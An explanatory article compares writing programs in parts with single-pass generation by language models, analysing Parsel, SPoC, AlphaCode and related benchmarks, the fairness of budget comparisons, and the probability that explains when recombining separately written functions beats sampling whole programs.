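# Writing programs in parts or in one pass: hierarchical decomposition and single-pass code generation with language models

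## What is the difference between writing a program in parts and writing it in one pass?

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. Source code is text, so such a model can write software. It usually does this by single-pass generation, in which the model reads the task, may reason about it, and then writes the complete program in one continuous output. In decomposition, the model or a person first splits the task into parts (functions, methods or modules), the model writes each part separately, and ordinary software joins them. Human programmers nearly always work in parts, but decomposition is less clearly the better choice for a model that can take a whole program into account while it writes.

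### One task, solved twice

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) includes a contest problem in which the input is a string of up to 65,000 digits, each from 1 to 9. The program must count the substrings (unbroken runs of digits) that form an even number. For 1234 the answer is 6, because the runs 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234 are even.

A number is even when its last digit is even, so an even digit in position 4 ends exactly four even substrings. The answer is therefore the sum of the positions of the even digits. A single-pass solution might look like this:

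```python
input()                       # the length; not needed
digits = input().strip()
total = 0
for i, d in enumerate(digits):
    if d in "2468":
        total += i + 1
print(total)
```

Under decomposition the model starts with a plan:

```python
def read_digits() -> str:
    """Read two lines of input and return the second."""

def even_positions(digits: str) -> list[int]:
    """Return the positions of the even digits, counting from 1."""

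def count_even_substrings(digits: str) -> int:
    """Return the sum of even_positions(digits)."""
```

The line that gives a function's name, its inputs and the type of its output is the function signature. The description in quotation marks beneath it is the docstring. Nothing here does any work yet. The model now takes each entry in a separate request and writes the missing code, the implementation. Joined together, the parts give:

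```python
def read_digits():
    input()
    return input().strip()

def even_positions(digits):
    return [i for i, d in enumerate(digits, start=1) if d in "2468"]

def count_even_substrings(digits):
    return sum(even_positions(digits))

print(count_even_substrings(read_digits()))
```

A call graph records which function calls which. Here the last line calls `read_digits` and `count_even_substrings`, and `count_even_substrings` calls `even_positions`. A unit test runs one piece of code on a known input and checks the output, for example that `even_positions("1234")` returns `[2, 4]`.

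Both programs do the same computation, and a single-pass program can contain functions too. They differ in how much the model could see as it wrote. In the single pass, it had just written a loop that counts from 0, so it could add the missing 1. In the split version, the request for `count_even_substrings` includes only a description of `even_positions`. If the plan had left out "counting from 1", one implementation of `even_positions` might count from 1 and another from 0, while one implementation of `count_even_substrings` might add up the positions unchanged and another might first add 1 to each. All four implementations are sensible, but for 1234, two of the four pairings print 6, one prints 4 and one prints 8.

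The interface between two parts is everything about one that the other depends on, including names, argument order, data formats, shared state and errors raised. A wrong 4 or 8 in this example is therefore an interface error. One possible remedy is recombination, which means writing several implementations of each part and testing the combinations as complete programs. In this example, it would find a working pair.

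Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, put the difference into two formulas. Let $D$ be the plan, $I_1, \ldots, I_n$ the implementations, and $\pi$ the probability that the model writes a given text. A model that writes a plan and then the whole program in one go follows

$$\pi(D)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(I_i \mid I_1,\ldots,I_{i-1},D),$$

while a model that writes the parts separately follows

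$$\pi(D)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(I_i \mid D).$$

When a program is written in parts, each part's implementation depends only on the plan, so the plan must specify everything the parts have to agree on. Decugis and colleagues accept that this reduces precision and expect no gain from it on a single attempt. The format tax is the accuracy a model loses on one attempt because it must answer in parts.

Some designs fall between these two approaches. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares several strategies, including one in which the model writes each method without seeing the others and another in which it writes the methods one by one and can see the earlier ones.

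### Why people who study AI oversight care

Some proposals for supervising AI on tasks too large for a person to judge depend on the same kind of splitting. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model trains to reproduce the result. Ought's *Factored Cognition* names the general idea of breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) lists many approaches that build on amplification. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a fixed algorithm doing the splitting,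 so the experiments don't show whether real tasks split well. They also concede that solving pieces independently can be much less efficient than solving the whole problem at once, though their scheme only needs splitting to help at all. Code is a good place to look for evidence about splitting, because anyone can run the joined program and see whether it works. It is not an exact parallel, because in amplification the person sees each answer before choosing the next question, whereas in the scheme of Decugis and colleagues the plan is complete before any part exists.

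### Tests: visible, hidden and home-made

Visible tests come with the task, and a system may run its candidate programs on them any number of times. Programs are graded on hidden tests, which the system should never have access to. A system can also write its own tests, which helps when there are few visible ones, but the model has to predict the correct output for each input and can get it wrong.

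AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, used all three in some form. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes how the system wrote up to millions of programs per problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which could still leave thousands. A second model then wrote new test inputs, without expected outputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on those inputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to ten in total. The hidden tests were used only after this selection.

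Hidden tests can be too weak to catch wrong programs. Li and colleagues took 50 problems from each of several benchmarks, all with tests that a small version of their model had passed, and read one accepted program for each problem. On APPS, 60% of the programs were wrong, and on HumanEval, a set of short functions, 30% were. On their own CodeContests, adding tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the figure from 62% to 4%. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a false-positive rate below 1% for APPS problems with two tests, but they divided the false positives by all the two-test problems that the model had not truly solved. Their model passed the tests on 12 two-test problems, and 8 of those passes were false positives.

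Tests can accept even a correct program that is too slow for the largest inputs. For the even-substrings problem, Hendrycks and colleagues show a program by GPT-2, an early language model, that checks every substring and passes all 18 tests. At the permitted maximum of 65,000 digits, it would have to check more than two billion substrings. Weak tests matter for decomposition because recombination produces thousands of candidate programs, and each one is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

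### pass@k and the sample budget

The standard score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Simply drawing k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one:

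$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@3 comes to 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

The sample budget is how much a method may generate per problem, measured in complete programs or in tokens. It greatly affects how many problems a method solves. Codex, the OpenAI model in that 2021 work, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. The whole gain came from the extra attempts, since none of the programs were written in parts.

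pass@k also assumes that someone who knows the hidden tests picks out the correct attempt. A real user has no such helper. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a further-trained Codex, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the program to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token solved only 44.5%. AlphaCode's measure sits between these extremes: draw k programs, submit at most ten. Its best result on CodeContests under that rule was 34.2%.

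### The benchmarks

HumanEval consists of 164 short Python functions, each to be written from a signature and a docstring. *ClassEval-Pro* reports that by early 2026 the strongest models solved more than 90% of them on the first attempt, so HumanEval can no longer show much difference between methods. APPS has 10,000 problems, from beginners' exercises to olympiad tasks, and CodeContests consists of contest problems with the stricter tests described above. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) attaches a release date to every contest problem, so that testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. One DeepSeek model did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, which suggests that it had trained on the older ones.

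Class-level benchmarks such as ClassEval (100 tasks) and ClassEval-Pro (300 tasks) require a model to write a whole class, which is a group of functions that share data. These functions can therefore conflict through the data they store as well as the values they pass to one another.

Repository-level sets deal with entire software projects. SWE-bench, the best known, gives the model an existing project and a bug report, so somebody else has already designed the parts. OpenAI stopped using its refined version, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited problems, and evidence that every frontier model tested had seen some of the tasks in training. Sets that start from an empty folder are a better test of planning. *RPG* (2025) introduced RepoCraft, which asks for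 counterparts of six well-known Python projects under disguised names. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the agent gets a single requirements document, and in December 2025 the strongest agents passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average. By October 2026, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Zero2Repo* that GPT-6 Astra had built 15 of 17 projects that passed every hidden test. The two figures don't measure a rate of progress, because the tasks differ and 11 of the 17 come from projects the models had very likely met in training. They are still a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from older models' failures.

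### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can credit a gain to decomposition only if the split and single-pass methods use the same model, budget, access to tests, and way of choosing the final answer. Results from Codex show how much a difference in the budget or the way of choosing can distort the comparison on its own. If a split method uses tests to pick its answer and the single-pass baseline submits its first attempt, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the tests.

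Matching the budget at a single point isn't enough either, because the winner can change along the way. Decugis and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to write whole programs (with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method) and to write parts for recombination. These are the shares of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

| Tokens per problem | Whole programs (GRPO) | Recombined parts |
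| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

At 5,000 tokens, splitting a program into parts did clearly worse than writing it in one pass, but at 500,000 it did better. Its lead at 500,000 is smaller than it looks, because other training methods for whole programs reached 46% there.

Comparing the two approaches also requires choosing what to count. Tokens are a natural unit, but Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, measure generated code by the number of complete programs it amounts to. Neither unit includes the compute used to run the candidates. In their large-budget tests, Decugis and colleagues ran up to 4,096 combinations per plan, about 80 times as many programs as the same number of model calls would have produced if each call had written a whole program. They argue that running code takes little compute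 compared with generating it, which is usually true for contest problems but much less so for a project whose tests take an hour.

### Top-down design and SPoC

Splitting a program before writing it is old advice. Structured programming, a school of thought that took hold around 1970, taught top-down design, in which a programmer states what the whole program must do, divides that into a few steps, and keeps dividing until each step is small enough to write directly. Early AI research found that the parts also need to be fairly independent. *Lifeworld Analysis* describes Herbert Simon's view that complex systems must be "nearly decomposable", like a building whose walls limit how much one room disturbs the next, and Gerald Sussman's study of block-stacking, in which bugs arose when the subtasks were not separate enough.

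Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built *SPoC*, an early case of recombination with learned parts, before language models could write whole programs reliably. They collected 18,356 short C++ programs from easy contest problems and paid 59 crowdworkers to describe the code line by line in plain English (pseudocode). A translation model then proposed 100 candidate code lines for each line of pseudocode. A search joined the most probable candidates for each line, compiled the program and ran it on the visible tests. If the program failed, the search swapped in the next candidate for some line and tried again, testing combinations in order of overall probability. The final program counted only if it passed hidden tests.

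The top candidate for each line was right 84–87% of the time. If errors were independent, a program of about 15 lines, each with an 85% chance of being right, would be entirely right only about 9% of the time. The actual figure was higher but still low, at 18.2% on problems absent from the training data. Conflicts between individually correct lines reduced it only slightly, to 17.8%. Most failures therefore came from incorrect lines, which search can fix if the list of candidates includes a correct one. With up to 100 compilations, a search that used compiler errors to guess which line was wrong raised the success rate across the test data from 25.6% to 44.7%.

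Two things made the result look better than it was. About 26% of the lines had no pseudocode, and *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) points out that SPoC filled them in with the true code. More importantly, the crowdworkers wrote their descriptions from finished, working programs, so SPoC never had to work out what the parts should be.

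## How does Parsel turn a written sketch into a working program?

Unlike SPoC, Parsel uses a language model to write the plan as well as the code. A group at Stanford released it in December 2022, having started it as a teaching aid. According to Stanford HAI's *New Tool Helps AI and Humans Learn To Code Better* (2023), the group wanted beginners to practise breaking problems down without having to deal with a programming language's syntax, and then realised that language models have the opposite problem, in that they are good at syntax but poor at breaking problems down.

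Parsel is both a small language for writing plans and the software that turns a plan into a program. The full pipeline has four steps. Language models carry out the first three, which are describing a solution in prose, translating the prose into a Parsel plan, and writing several implementations of each function in the plan. Ordinary software then searches for a combination of implementations that passes the tests.

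### From an idea to a plan

One example from Zelikman and colleagues is a puzzle that asks which cities should get airports so that all the cities are linked as cheaply as possible. Each road between two cities has a price, as does each city's airport, and any two cities with airports count as linked. Codex didn't seem able to solve this from the problem description alone.

The solution treats the sky as one more city, and an airport as a road from its city to the sky. The program then only has to find the cheapest set of roads that connects everything, called a minimum spanning tree, which is a textbook problem.

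Here is the plan in Parsel, with shorter descriptions and smaller tests than the original:

```
select_airport_cities(road_cost, airport_cost): list the cities that need airports
[[0,3,3],[3,0,3],[3,3,0]], [10,10,10] -> []
    sky_city_cost(road_cost, airport_cost): add the sky to the cost table
    [[0,5],[5,0]], [3,3] -> [[0,5,3],[5,0,3],[3,3,0]]
    minimum_spanning_tree(cost_table): find the cheapest links joining all nodes
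    [[0,5,3],[5,0,3],[3,3,0]] -> [[0,0,1],[0,0,1],[1,1,0]]
    final_node_connectors(links): list the nodes linked to the last node; if only one, list none
    [[0,0,1],[0,0,1],[1,1,0]] -> [0,1]
```

A line with a name, arguments and a colon is a description. A line with an arrow is a constraint, which in Python is a unit test. A function may call the functions indented beneath it, so `select_airport_cities` may call its three helpers. A plan can also contain references, which are the bare names of functions described elsewhere in the plan. A reference indicates to the model that the function above it should call the named function too.

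Parsel can also target languages other than Python. Zelikman and colleagues used it to produce a small proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and action plans for a simulated household robot. For the robot, the only constraint was that the simulator could execute the plan. Human raters judged Parsel's plans more accurate than directly generated ones in 69% of comparisons.

The researchers wrote the airport plan as the answer to a possible student assignment. In the contest experiments, models wrote the plans. The researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model for general text, the problem statement and asked it to think step by step, propose a clever algorithm and explain why it was correct. They then gave Codex the resulting prose, along with three examples of valid Parsel, to translate into Parsel. Codex had never been trained on Parsel and often wrote Python instead, so the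 researchers discouraged it from writing "def", the word that opens a Python function. GPT-4, OpenAI's much stronger model from 2023, needed only a description of the format.

### From a plan to many implementations

Parsel then prompts a code model for several versions of each function. For a helper such as `sky_city_cost`, the prompt contains little more than the helper's description and signature. For `select_airport_cities`, the prompt also lists the descriptions and signatures of the three helpers, each followed by a mock import of the finished helper from another file. The model therefore writes calls to helpers whose code isn't in the prompt and may not exist yet. As a result, any version of `minimum_spanning_tree` can go into any version of the main function, as long as both follow the plan.

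In the airport example, the generated main function has three lines, one for each helper. The original description of the spanning-tree function contains a typo ("minimum spanning true"), but Codex still wrote a correct version. Standard algorithms are easy to describe this way because naming them is nearly enough.

### Searching for a combination that works

The search needs the fewest checks when every function has tests and no functions call each other in a circle. Parsel starts with the functions that call no others. It runs the versions of `sky_city_cost` against that function's own tests, keeps one that passes, and does the same for the other two helpers. It then tests versions of `select_airport_cities` using the helpers it has already chosen. With four functions and eight versions of each, this takes at most 32 checks, while trying every combination could take 8⁴ = 4,096.

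When Parsel chooses a helper function's implementation before testing the functions that call it, it relies on the helper's own tests to catch mistakes. If a wrong version passes, every function that depends on the helper uses the faulty code. Parsel can generate new helpers when it finds no working version of a function that calls them, but this only helps if a test of some function that depends on the faulty helper fails.

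Tests on the parts can't catch a mistake in the plan, either. The airport program passes every test that Zelikman and colleagues gave it but is still wrong. Suppose there are two cities, a road between them costs 5, and an airport in either costs 3. All three helpers do what the tests above require. The spanning tree joins both cities to the sky, so the program recommends two airports for a total of 6, although the road alone would cost 5. This happens because the plan requires a link to the sky even when no airports are needed. A correct plan would also work out the cheapest network without airports and compare the two totals. Generating new implementations of the parts wouldn't fix this, because each part already matches its description.

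Functions that call each other need a different method. Another of the paper's examples produces Collatz sequences, in which an even number is halved, an odd number is tripled and increased by one, and the sequence stops at 1. In simplified form:

```
collatz_recursion(num, cur_list): use base_case at 1, otherwise recursion_rule
5, [] -> [5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1]
    base_case(num, cur_list): add the number and return the list
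    recursion_rule(num, cur_list): add the number, then continue with the next one
        collatz_recursion
```

The last line is a reference that lets `recursion_rule` call `collatz_recursion`, which in turn calls `recursion_rule`. Neither can run properly without the other, so Parsel can't choose an implementation for one first. Instead, it looks for groups in which following the calls from any function leads to every other function in the group. In graph theory, these are called strongly connected components. Within a group, Parsel tries combinations of implementations in random order until one passes all of the group's tests.

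Parsel treats functions without tests the same way. `base_case` calls no other function, so Parsel could implement it first if it had a test. Without one, the only way to check it is to run its parent, the function that calls it. Parsel therefore treats an untested function as dependent on its parent. The parent already depends on the child, so the two form a cycle and go in the same group. As a result, Parsel has to search for implementations of all three Collatz functions together.

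Checking helpers through their parent can produce a working program even when the plan is flawed. In one demonstration, the program had to advance Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules) by one step and then flip every cell. A model split the task into two helpers but gave each one the other's description. The program still worked because the search found a pair of implementations in which each function did what its name suggested.

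Grouping keeps the cost under control. If there are $k$ implementations of each of $n$ functions, an exhaustive search has to consider $k^n$ programs. If the functions fall into groups of sizes $g_1, \ldots, g_m$, and Parsel settles the groups one after another, it needs at most

$$k^{g_1} + k^{g_2} + \cdots + k^{g_m}$$

checks, leaving aside any backtracking. The largest exponent dominates this sum. Ten functions with eight implementations each allow about 1.07 billion combinations. If they form groups of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the limit is 512 + 512 + 64 + 8 + 8 = 1,104. Adding another small group adds a few checks, whereas adding one function to the largest group multiplies its share by eight.

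This saving depends on having tests for the parts. In the contest experiments, few functions had tests, so most of a plan would usually fall into one group. Parsel then had to try combinations by brute force, with a limit of 100,000 combinations per plan and 0.04 seconds for each. At worst, a single plan would take more than an hour of processor time.

### Results on contest problems

For the main experiment, Zelikman and colleagues used 1,000 competition-level problems from APPS. The models wrote eight plans per problem and 16 implementations of each function. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, against 14.5% for Codex writing whole programs. (The "75 percent" improvement that Stanford HAI reported is the ratio of these two figures.)

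Parsel had a larger budget than the baseline. The 14.5% matches a result in *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which drew 50 programs per problem from Codex. Parsel's eight plans with 16 implementations each amount to 128 complete programs. In the CodeT experiments, the share of problems solved rose from 6.3% with 10 programs to 14.5% with 50. If it had kept rising by the same amount each time the number of programs doubled, 128 programs would have solved about 19%. This rough extrapolation suggests that a good part of the 11-point gain came from the larger budget.

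Parsel also had far more chances to pass than the single-pass baseline. A problem counted as solved if any combination passed the tests, and eight plans with up to 100,000 combinations each allow as many as 800,000 candidates, compared with 50 for the baseline. The pass rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of combinations tested, so much of Parsel's success came from testing many combinations. Some of the extra passes may well be incorrect programs, since Li and colleagues had already found that many accepted APPS programs were wrong.

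The paper's showcase example has this problem. The task is to help a thief choose jewels for knapsacks of every size up to a limit, with as many as a million jewels on display. GPT-3's written plan was to fill in a table of best values, which is a sensible approach. The finished program has no table and instead uses a function that calls itself once for each jewel. Python by default stops a program at about 1,000 nested calls, so the program would crash on a large exhibition, although it passes three small tests, the largest with five jewels.

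Parsel did better than AlphaCode on these problems and appears to have used far fewer tokens. Zelikman and colleagues estimate that AlphaCode generated at least 20 billion tokens for its best result on them, and that Parsel generated roughly 7 million. But their own averages give a Parsel total of about 71 million (556 tokens per program × 128 programs × 1,000 problems), which is still more than 250 times fewer than AlphaCode.

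### Did the plan or the search do the work?

To test whether GPT-3's prose alone explained the gain, without any help from the splitting, Zelikman and colleagues had Codex translate the same prose solutions directly into Python, with 16 programs for each of eight solutions. Limited access to Codex restricted the test to 100 randomly chosen problems. This version solved only six of them, all of which Parsel had also solved.

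This is good evidence that the prose alone didn't produce the improvement. It is weaker evidence that splitting the problem helped, because the direct version did suspiciously badly. With 128 programs per problem, it solved about the same share of problems as Codex did in the CodeT experiments with 10 programs and no plan. Perhaps using GPT-3's ideas made Codex's programs worse, or the limit of 1,000 tokens per program cut off long solutions, while Parsel allowed up to 500 tokens for each function.

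The comparison also changed two things at once. The direct version wrote whole programs and had 16 candidates per plan, while Parsel wrote separate functions and had up to 100,000. Zelikman and colleagues didn't report an experiment that split the programs but tested only 16 fixed combinations, which would have shown how much splitting contributes without recombination.

### Results with GPT-4

HumanEval problems are much easier, which made it practical to use GPT-4 and to have it write its own tests. The researchers asked GPT-4 for tests 100 times per problem and pooled the results. Some of these tests were bound to be wrong, so the researchers chose among programs with a method from CodeT. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, and favours groups that contain many programs and pass many tests. The assumption is that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to be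 wrong in different ways.

Zelikman and colleagues reported these results:

| Method | Complete programs per problem | Who or what picks the answer | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier result | 1 | First attempt | 67% |
| GPT-4, whole programs | 32 | Generated tests | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 with Parsel | About 28 | Generated tests | 85.1% |
| GPT-4, whole programs | 64 | Hidden tests | 82.3% |
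| GPT-4 with Parsel | 64 | Hidden tests | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, whole programs | 128 | Hidden tests | 84.1% |
| GPT-4 with Parsel | 128 | Hidden tests | 93.9% |

With Parsel, GPT-4's score on HumanEval's 164 problems rose from 67% to 85%. But GPT-4 writing whole programs reached 81.1% when it had a similar number of samples and the same generated tests. So about 14 of the 18 points came from extra samples and tests, and about four points, or six to seven problems, came from Parsel. Earlier CodeT experiments had already shown that generated tests help without splitting programs into parts, raising Codex's HumanEval score from 47.0% to 65.8%.

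Parsel's lead grows to nine or ten points when the hidden tests pick the answer, so Parsel often produced a correct program that a user without those tests might not have found. As on APPS, the counts also don't reflect the difference in the number of candidates. Eight implementations of each function in a four-function plan can be combined into 4,096 candidates, while eight whole programs are only eight candidates.

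With 128 programs per problem, GPT-4 solved 18 problems only with Parsel and two only without it. In a sample of 50, the problems it solved only with Parsel needed 4.2 functions on average, compared with 2.8 for those it could also solve alone. Eight of the 18 solutions had six or more functions. This could mean that splitting helps most on problems with many steps, but it could equally well mean that the gains came from search, because more functions give more combinations to try. With eight implementations of each function, going from 2.8 functions to 4.2 raises the number of possible programs from roughly 340 to 6,200.

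All these results come from models of 2022 and 2023, and the baseline soon became outdated. In *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured GPT-4 at 82.9% with a single attempt per problem, about what Zelikman and colleagues had got with 64 attempts. OpenAI had probably updated the model in between. In the same comparison, GPT-4 with 11 whole programs and generated tests scored 90.9%, higher than Parsel's published 85%. Nobody reran Parsel on the newer model, so the comparison isn't fair to it, but its four-point advantage may not have lasted.

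### Where Parsel failed

One of the two problems that GPT-4 could solve only without Parsel was `decimal_to_binary`, which converts a number to binary by repeatedly halving it and recording the remainders. Parsel's plans often gave the halving to a helper called `update_decimal`, and expected it to change the number held by the function that called it. In Python a helper can't do that. The following code is a simplified reconstruction of the mistake:

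```python
def update_decimal(decimal):
    decimal = decimal // 2        # changes only a local copy

def divide_by_2_with_remainder(decimal):
    remainder = calculate_remainder(decimal)
    update_decimal(decimal)
    return decimal, remainder     # decimal is still the old number
```

This is an interface error, because the caller relies on shared state that doesn't exist. Recombination can fix it if some implementations of the helper happen to return the new number and some implementations of the caller happen to use it. That is unlikely when the plan describes the helper as updating the number, since all the implementations follow that description. A model writing the whole conversion in one pass would normally keep the number in a single loop, so the error wouldn't arise.

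The other problem, `decode_cyclic`, is weaker evidence about the effect of splitting a program into parts. GPT-4's whole-program solutions were nearly identical to one printed in the 2021 Codex paper, so GPT-4 may have reproduced that solution from its training data.

With CodeGen, a weaker open model with 2.7 billion parameters, Parsel solved none of the 25 APPS problems tried, using the same budget as for Codex.

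### A person writes the plan

To find out which step limited Parsel's performance, one of the researchers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote Parsel plans by hand for ten random competition-level problems from APPS. The software still handled the implementations. The researcher solved five of the ten problems in six hours. With plans by GPT-3 and eight attempts per problem, Parsel solved two. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that writing the plan is a key bottleneck, since the rest of the system could often produce a correct program from a good plan.

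The conclusion is plausible, but five against two is a small difference on ten problems, and the person had other advantages. They could see what failed and revise the plan, while GPT-3 made its attempts without feedback. They also wrote tests for nearly every helper, so Parsel could settle on an implementation of each part separately. And they worked out much of the program in their descriptions. One description gives the formula for each entry of Pascal's triangle, the order in which to fill in a second table, and when to take remainders to keep the numbers small. GPT-3's jewel plan seems to have been far vaguer, since three of its five functions ended up with the same description.

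A larger demonstration has a similar limitation. Parsel built a working interpreter for the programming language Lisp from a plan with 21 functions, well beyond the length of a typical contest solution. But the researchers had translated the plan from an existing Python program and supplied tests for most of its functions.

Two later lines of work respond to this bottleneck. Decugis and colleagues found that models planned poorly without training for it, so they kept Parsel's scheme and trained a model to write better plans. Chen, Tang and colleagues objected to fixing the whole plan before writing any code, so they let the model add functions as it wrote the program.

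## Why can recombining parts beat sampling whole programs?

Parsel solved more problems as it tested more combinations of the same functions, without calling the model again. Simple probability explains how testing more combinations can help and when it can't.

### What independence costs and what it buys

A model that writes each function from the plan alone loses precision because it can't fit one function to the choices it made in another, but the functions become interchangeable. In a single-pass program, the third function fits the two above it and may not work with those from another attempt. If the model writes $k$ versions of each of $n$ functions, it makes $nk$ short generations, plus one for the plan, and the software can combine the versions into $k^n$ programs. For example, four functions with eight versions each take 33 calls and give 4,096 programs.

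In principle, those 32 functions take about as many tokens as eight whole programs, since each program would also contain four functions. In practice, the number varies a lot. Decugis and colleagues report that, after training, Qwen 2.5 7B used about 4,000 tokens for one plan with eight implementations of each function, equivalent to seven whole programs from the GRPO-trained version. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, used about 10,500, equivalent to 49 whole programs. These figures count only the text the models generated, and every request for a function also had to include the problem and the plan.

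### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a program needs four functions, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the rest. A whole program is then right with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and the chance that at least one of eight whole programs is right is

$$1-(1-0.0625)^8 \approx 0.40.$$

Now suppose the model writes eight versions of each function separately. All eight versions of a given function are wrong only once in 256 times. A correct combination exists if every function has at least one correct version, which has probability

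$$(1-0.5^8)^4 \approx 0.98.$$

Sampling whole programs would take about 65 attempts to reach the same figure, because three correct functions are discarded if the fourth is wrong, whereas recombination can reuse them. The gap widens as programs grow. With ten functions, eight versions of each still give a 96% chance, and matching that with whole programs would take more than 3,000 attempts.

### Adding the interface

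So far the example assumes that correct functions always work together. Let $q$ be the probability that the plan's interfaces are sound, so that functions that match their descriptions also fit each other. The chance of finding a correct combination then falls to $0.98q$, and recombination loses its advantage once $q$ drops to about 0.41. With only one version of each function, writing the functions separately succeeds with probability $0.0625q$, which is never higher than the 0.0625 for a single pass.

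Zelikman and colleagues argue that if the functions are at all independent, testing every combination is clearly more likely to succeed than testing $k$ programs made from the same functions. This is true because those $k$ programs are among the combinations. But the model also wrote the parts of those $k$ programs separately. Programs written in a single pass aren't subject to $q$, so the argument doesn't settle whether recombining parts is better than writing whole programs in one pass.

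Only mismatches that affect every version lower $q$. Suppose the plan doesn't specify where counting starts, and each version of two functions uses one of two conventions at random. With two versions of each function, the chance that at least one pair agrees is 7/8. With eight versions of each, a matching pair is almost certain. Recombination can't fix a mismatch that follows from the plan, because every version has it.

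A system can also try several plans. With eight versions of each function, the threshold stays at 0.41, because each new plan takes as much compute as eight more whole programs and both methods' chances of success rise together. With four versions of each function and twice as many plans, the threshold falls to about 0.29, if plans fail independently and take little compute to write. When the interfaces may be wrong, part of the budget is therefore better used for new plans than for more versions of the same functions.

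How much recombination can help also depends on how good the model is. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger models, again with four functions.

| Chance that each function is right | Eight whole programs | Eight versions of each function, sound interfaces | Value of q at which the advantage disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.3% | 48% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 40% | 98% | 0.41 |
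| 90% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | 0.9998 |

Recombination helps most when the model usually fails at each part but sometimes succeeds. If the model writes each function correctly 90% of the time, a sample of eight whole programs will almost always include a correct one, so splitting the program into parts brings little benefit and risks interface errors.

Better models therefore gain less from recombination on a program of a given size. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same formula, in which a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, and points out that small gains in $p$ greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. A program is more likely right than wrong up to six functions at 90% accuracy per function, and up to 68 at 99%. The formula is a simplification, because the paper also finds that accuracy per step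 isn't constant over long tasks and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

### Choosing by vote instead of by test

Recombination needs a test that can recognise a correct program. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) correct errors in the parts without such a test, by voting. Their system solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It made a separate model call for each vote on a single move, and accepted a move once that move had $k$ more votes than any other.

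In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. If each vote is right with probability $p$, the correct move then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p$ = 0.9 and $k$ = 3, this is about 99.9%. With $p$ = 0.5, it stays at 50% however large $k$ is. Voting requires the correct answer to be the most common one, whereas recombination can succeed with a single correct version of each part. But voting settles each step before the next one begins, so the number of combinations never grows. The system also didn't have to plan how to divide the puzzle into steps, because the researchers defined them in advance.

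### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Recombination fails if the model can never write one of the functions correctly, since every combination then includes a wrong version of it. A function that the model rarely gets right is nearly as bad. If one of the four functions in the example succeeds 1% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of a correct combination falls from 98% to under 8%. That is still better than the 1% chance from sampling eight whole programs, but most of the samples are now of the three functions that weren't the problem. Zelikman and colleagues suggest splitting the difficult function further. If the only tests are for the whole program, though, you can't tell from a failed search which function to split.

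The example also assumes that the versions of a function fail independently. Suppose instead that the model gets half of all functions right every time and the other half wrong every time. It still averages 50% per function, but eight versions of a function are no better than one, and a four-function program succeeds 6.25% of the time under either method. Decugis and colleagues found that different parts of a program mostly succeed or fail independently, but that doesn't show whether versions of the same part do.

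There is some evidence that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. In N-version programming, an old technique for making software reliable, several versions of a program run side by side and vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with versions written by AI agents and found that the failures clustered in a few recurring families of bugs, even across different agents and programming languages. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. Versions can thus look different and still fail on the same inputs, which is why *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures differences in code and differences in failures separately. Shared errors do less harm to recombination than to voting, because recombination needs only one correct version of each part. But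 under decomposition the plan is the specification for every part, so a mistake in a part's description can make all versions of that part wrong.

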